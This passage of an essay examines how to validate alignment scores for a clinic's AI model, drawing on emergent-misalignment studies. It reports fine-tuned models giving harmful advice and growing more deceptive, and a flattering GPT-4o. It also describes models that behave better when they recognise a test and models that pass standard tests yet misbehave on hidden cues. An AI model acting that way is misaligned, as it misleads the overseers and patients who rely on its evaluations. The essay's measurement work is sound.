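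The clinic is in a similar position. A pharmacist's judgement is a good criterion for whether a dose is right, but nobody has an equally good criterion for whether an assistant acts in patients' interests. The clinic therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, none of them decisive. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the concept itself.

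Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. An alignment score of 85% might justify letting the assistant draft replies about paperwork but not about medicines. Messick describes two ways a score can fail, and many scores fail in both. A score can be too narrow, like one that counts wrong doses but ignores harm to a patient's family. It can also reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of a reply.

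Researchers who build tests for language models often don't check whether the tests measure what they are meant to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% had a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example.

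Also in 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues proposed a framework for checking five kinds of validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it to tests of whether AI agents could escape human control, but leaves out the comparison with a validated standard because no such standard exists.

### Six tests of the clinic's score

| Test | Data the clinic needs | Result that counts against the score |
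|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of possible harms, from incidents, complaints and clinicians | A serious harm that no part of the score can register |
| Agreement with experts | A fresh random audit by experts who had no part in the first | A gap between score and audit too large for chance |
| Separation from liking and length | Pairs of replies with the same content but a different tone or length | The warmer or longer reply scores higher |
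| Prediction | Follow-up calls to a random sample of patients, after the score is final | Harm is as common where the score is high as where it is low |
| Planted faults | Good drafts, copies with a serious fault, and copies with a harmless change | The score hardly reacts to the faults, or reacts to the harmless changes |
| Equal meaning | A separate audit for each language and patient group | Groups with the same score get different results from experts |

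People who design scores tend to include what is easy to count. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance and only 30% covered anything centred on people. The clinic's audit also has a gap, because experts who grade one draft at a time can't tell whether older patients get slightly worse advice. The clinic could check this by comparing pass rates across age groups.

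For the second test, the clinic can't rely on the audit it used to correct its automated judge, because that correction makes the score agree with the audit's grades. It should also have two experts independently grade some of the new drafts. If the experts disagree on a fifth of those drafts, the standard is unclear, and a mismatch between their grades and the score is only weak evidence that the score is wrong.

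Good agreement on one set of answers may not carry over to another. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), an automated judge agreed closely with people on 320 answers (a kappa of 0.871) and found 85% of the misaligned ones. A separate rater then checked 80 answers from the paper's other experiments, including borderline cases. The rater confirmed all 14 that the judge flagged and found 20 more misaligned answers, so the judge caught 14 of 34 (41%). The researchers did not draw those 80 at random, so 41% is not the judge's general catch rate, but a clinic that had seen only the first result would have expected the judge to catch far more.

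Leaving out the cases where a model's estimates and people's ratings differ most makes agreement look better than it is. Hong and Potteiger report that the correlation between GPT-4.1's estimates and customers' ratings rises from 0.65 to 0.914 when such conversations are removed. They acknowledge that this is not validation, because nothing shows that the model could have identified those conversations itself.

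The score and patients' star ratings can correlate without contamination, because a clear and correct reply deserves to do well on both. Comparing replies with edited versions of themselves is a better test. If adding two friendly sentences raises the judge's pass rate from 80% to 88% while the advice stays the same, the judge is rewarding friendliness. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o is an example of the harm that can come from treating users' approval as proof of quality.

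To test whether the score predicts harm, the clinic should calculate it first and then phone patients to ask what they did. Serious harm is too rare to compare, but the clinic can count patients who took a wrong dose or delayed urgent care. It should also count complaints, though patients won't complain about mistakes they don't notice. The clinic has to use the score of the delivered replies, because nobody acted on the drafts that reviewers stopped. It also has to record what it did in response to the score, because adding pharmacists wherever the score is low, for example, may reduce harm there and make a useful score seem to predict nothing.

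A planted-fault test gives the clearest answer because the clinic already knows which drafts are faulty. Suppose the clinic takes 1,000 drafts that experts have passed and puts a serious fault, such as a double dose or a missing warning, into 100 of them. The true pass rate falls by ten percentage points. If the judge's pass rate falls by only four, the judge misses most of these faults, and the corrected score depends on whether the experts find them in the audit. The clinic can also make harmless changes, such as a different greeting, to a second set of copies to see whether the judge is reacting to faults or to anything unusual. The planted faults should include omissions and answers that agree with a patient's mistaken belief, since a judge that catches wrong numbers may still miss those.

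The last test is whether 85% means the same for everybody. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a measure that is valid in one condition may not be equivalent in another. Suppose the clinic receives Dutch and Arabic replies, and the judge passes 90% of the replies in each language, while experts fluent in each language pass 85% of the Dutch ones and 70% of the Arabic ones. A single correction would overstate the quality of the Arabic replies. The clinic would need to audit about 120 replies in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

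### Judges that score from 0 to 100

Many published alignment scores come from one line of research. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment and measured it using an automated judge, with thresholds of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence. Africa and Mani later used the same method.

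Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most later studies kept this method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, adopts both thresholds as established by prior work. But repeated use does not show that misalignment begins at 30. The judge instructions that Africa and Mani print explain only the two ends of the scale, "totally misaligned" and "totally aligned", and leave the meaning of a 30 to the judge.

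Africa and Mani checked whether their own results depended on the cut-off. They had first made models misaligned and then trained them to answer more consistently, and they wanted to know whether the second step reduced the misalignment. For 75 training runs, they recalculated the result at five cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
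| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

The effect has the same direction at every cut-off, but its size varies by a factor of four. The results are identical at 25 and 30, and again at 35 and 40, as we would expect if the judge gave almost only multiples of ten. In that case, the test effectively used only three cut-offs. The choice of runs also mattered more than the choice of cut-off, since misalignment fell in only 72% of the 160 runs in the paper's main analysis.

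This kind of check can't establish validity because every row uses the same judge's scores. If the judge gave polite answers higher scores, and the extra training had made the models more polite, misalignment would appear to fall at every cut-off. Schreiber and Goldstein ran a similar check, comparing the average score with the share of answers below a threshold, and the two methods agreed in all 23 cases. That shows their conclusion doesn't depend on how they summarised the scores, but showing that the scores were right would require evidence from outside the judge, such as human grades or planted faults.

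The treatment of refusals can matter more than the threshold. Africa and Mani and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) both use a threshold of 30, but the former score a clear refusal as 100, while the latter excludes refusals. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them misaligned, and a new version refuses half the questions at random, leaving 50 answers, 10 of them misaligned. The misalignment rate drops from 20% to 10% if refusals count as aligned, but stays at 20% if they are excluded.

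Neither rule for scoring refusals is right for every question. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as aligned when the danger lies in complying, as with requests about weapons, and exclude it when they are checking an answer against a fact. The choice of rule could barely have affected Africa and Mani's recalculation, because only about 1.2% of the answers were refusals, but it could decide the result at our clinic.

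The coherence threshold excludes incoherent answers because a judge may rate gibberish as harmful, but it can also make a model seem less misaligned than it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers strengthened an internal signal that made a model misbehave. Beyond a certain strength, most of the model's answers became incoherent, and the measured misalignment fell. Anyone who excludes answers should report how many they excluded.

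Studies of emergent misalignment also amount to a planted-fault test of this scoring method, because the researchers know which models they trained on bad examples. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets of such examples. They compared the eight questions that most studies use with their own benchmark of 3,202 items on eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code or on bad answers to mathematics questions scored an average of 0.00 on the usual questions. But on the longer benchmark, the insecure code led to more discrimination and the bad mathematics answers led to more deception. Deception rose by 31% of the gap between the models' original rates and 100%, or very roughly 9 to 17 percentage points.

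The method can also give high scores where the training data was harmless. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained some models on unusual aesthetic tastes and others on scatological ones. The judge classified 5.9% of the first group's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. Gupta and colleagues conclude that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. But the judge may have classified answers as misaligned when they were merely crude or odd, and people would have to read the answers to find out.

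Across the 104 trained models, the single rate still correlated at 0.84 with the average change on the longer benchmark, but it is much worse at showing what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the usual questions, and in 68% of them, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Their benchmark relies on automated judges and a cut-off of 30, so it doesn't settle which models are misaligned.

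### Scoring the reviewers

People may change their ratings when the ratings affect their own standing. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. In September 2022, X began scoring raters by whether they agreed with a note's eventual status, and new contributors needed a high enough score to write notes.

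In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,202 users who were active both before and after the change. They estimated the position of each user and each note on a political spectrum, then measured the correlation between how closely the two positions matched and whether the user rated the note helpful. The correlation fell from 0.792 before the change to 0.525 after it.

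The researchers think this change came from users conforming, although by itself it could also mean that people had begun to judge notes more fairly. Other changes point to conformity. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved towards the centre. Users on that side also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes than other users did. The study had no comparison group without the new rule, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole change.

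The incentive would be worse at a clinic where reviewers miss most errors. Suppose three physicians review the same wrong draft, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of catching the error. If one catches it, there is a 44% chance that both colleagues approved the draft. In that case, a clinic that scored reviewers by agreement would penalise the only one who was right, and reviewers would learn to approve whatever their colleagues approve.

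Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their usual views, even if they disagree with the majority. In tests on Community Notes data, this reduced average prediction error by 5.7%. The rule would work poorly in the clinic, where nearly every draft gets approved, because a physician who approves everything is extremely predictable and would therefore get more weight.

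The clinic should instead test reviewers on drafts with planted errors and compare their decisions with those of experts who haven't seen them. It should also count wrongly rejected drafts, or reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. Reviewers may still learn to recognize planted errors, so the clinic should keep changing the errors and compare the catch rate for them with the catch rate from its ordinary audit.

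### How many answers a rare failure requires

If the true rate of severe failures is *q*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen answers is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1 in 1,000 answers contains a severe failure, an audit of 3,000 answers has about a 5% chance of finding none. The clinic's limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean answers. Even after such an audit, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 1 in 1,000, or ten severe failures among a month's 10,000 drafts. In general, the upper limit after a clean audit of *n* answers is about 3/*n*.

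If the clinic found one severe failure, it would need about 4,700 audited answers to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and if it found two, it would need about 6,300. The upper limit on the rate after 3,000 answers with no failures found also rises to 1.25 in 1,000 if the experts recognise only 80% of severe failures. If the 3,000 answers came equally from three versions of the assistant, the clinic has 1,000 for each and can show only that each version's rate is below 3 in 1,000.

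Showing an improvement takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the clinic would have to audit about 47,000 drafts from each version. No realistic audit could cover that many, so a change in the clinic's score is almost no evidence about the rarest and worst failures. To learn more about those, the clinic has to use its invented messages about dangerous situations.

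### Models that recognise a test

The assistant may detect that invented messages are a test. If it then behaves more carefully than it does in normal use, its score will overstate its alignment. Training can produce this difference unintentionally. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment left models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

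The clinic's ordinary audit is less exposed to this problem because the clinic chooses the drafts after the assistant has written them, so the assistant can't tell which ones the experts will read. For invented messages, the clinic can check whether the assistant's drafts change when a message looks like a test. It could take real messages, replace names and other identifying details, and run each one twice, once through the ordinary system and once with signs of a test, such as a made-up patient number or instructions that mention an evaluation. Experts would grade both drafts without knowing which was which. If the assistant made clearly more mistakes in the ordinary setting, the clinic should stop counting test results towards the score.

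Equal results would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. It might also react to a cue that the clinic hasn't thought of, which is a good reason to keep auditing live drafts after the release.

### Whether alignment is too contested to score

Some people would say that none of these tests can succeed because people disagree about what alignment is. For example, one patient wants the assistant to respect her choices, while another wants it to talk him out of bad ones. Scoring alignment with a number means implicitly choosing between these views.

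The objection is a good argument against the score's name, but a weaker one against measurement. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on social science work that separates a broad background concept from a "systematised" one, which is defined specifically enough to test a measure against. The clinic can validate a score called "share of medicine replies that pharmacists found correct and complete", but not a score for alignment in general. People who disagree about autonomy can still agree on whether the dose was right, and the six tests are easier to apply to this narrower claim.

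Giving the score a narrow name doesn't remove every value judgement. Pharmacists may still disagree about whether a complete reply has to mention a rare side effect that will frighten most patients. People can also start to read the name more broadly. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) argues that the way people measure a concept changes how they understand it. If the clinic's managers get used to treating the pharmacists' score as the measure of a good assistant, they may stop asking about privacy or about harm to patients' families. The clinic can make this less likely by listing the harms it leaves out directly below the score.
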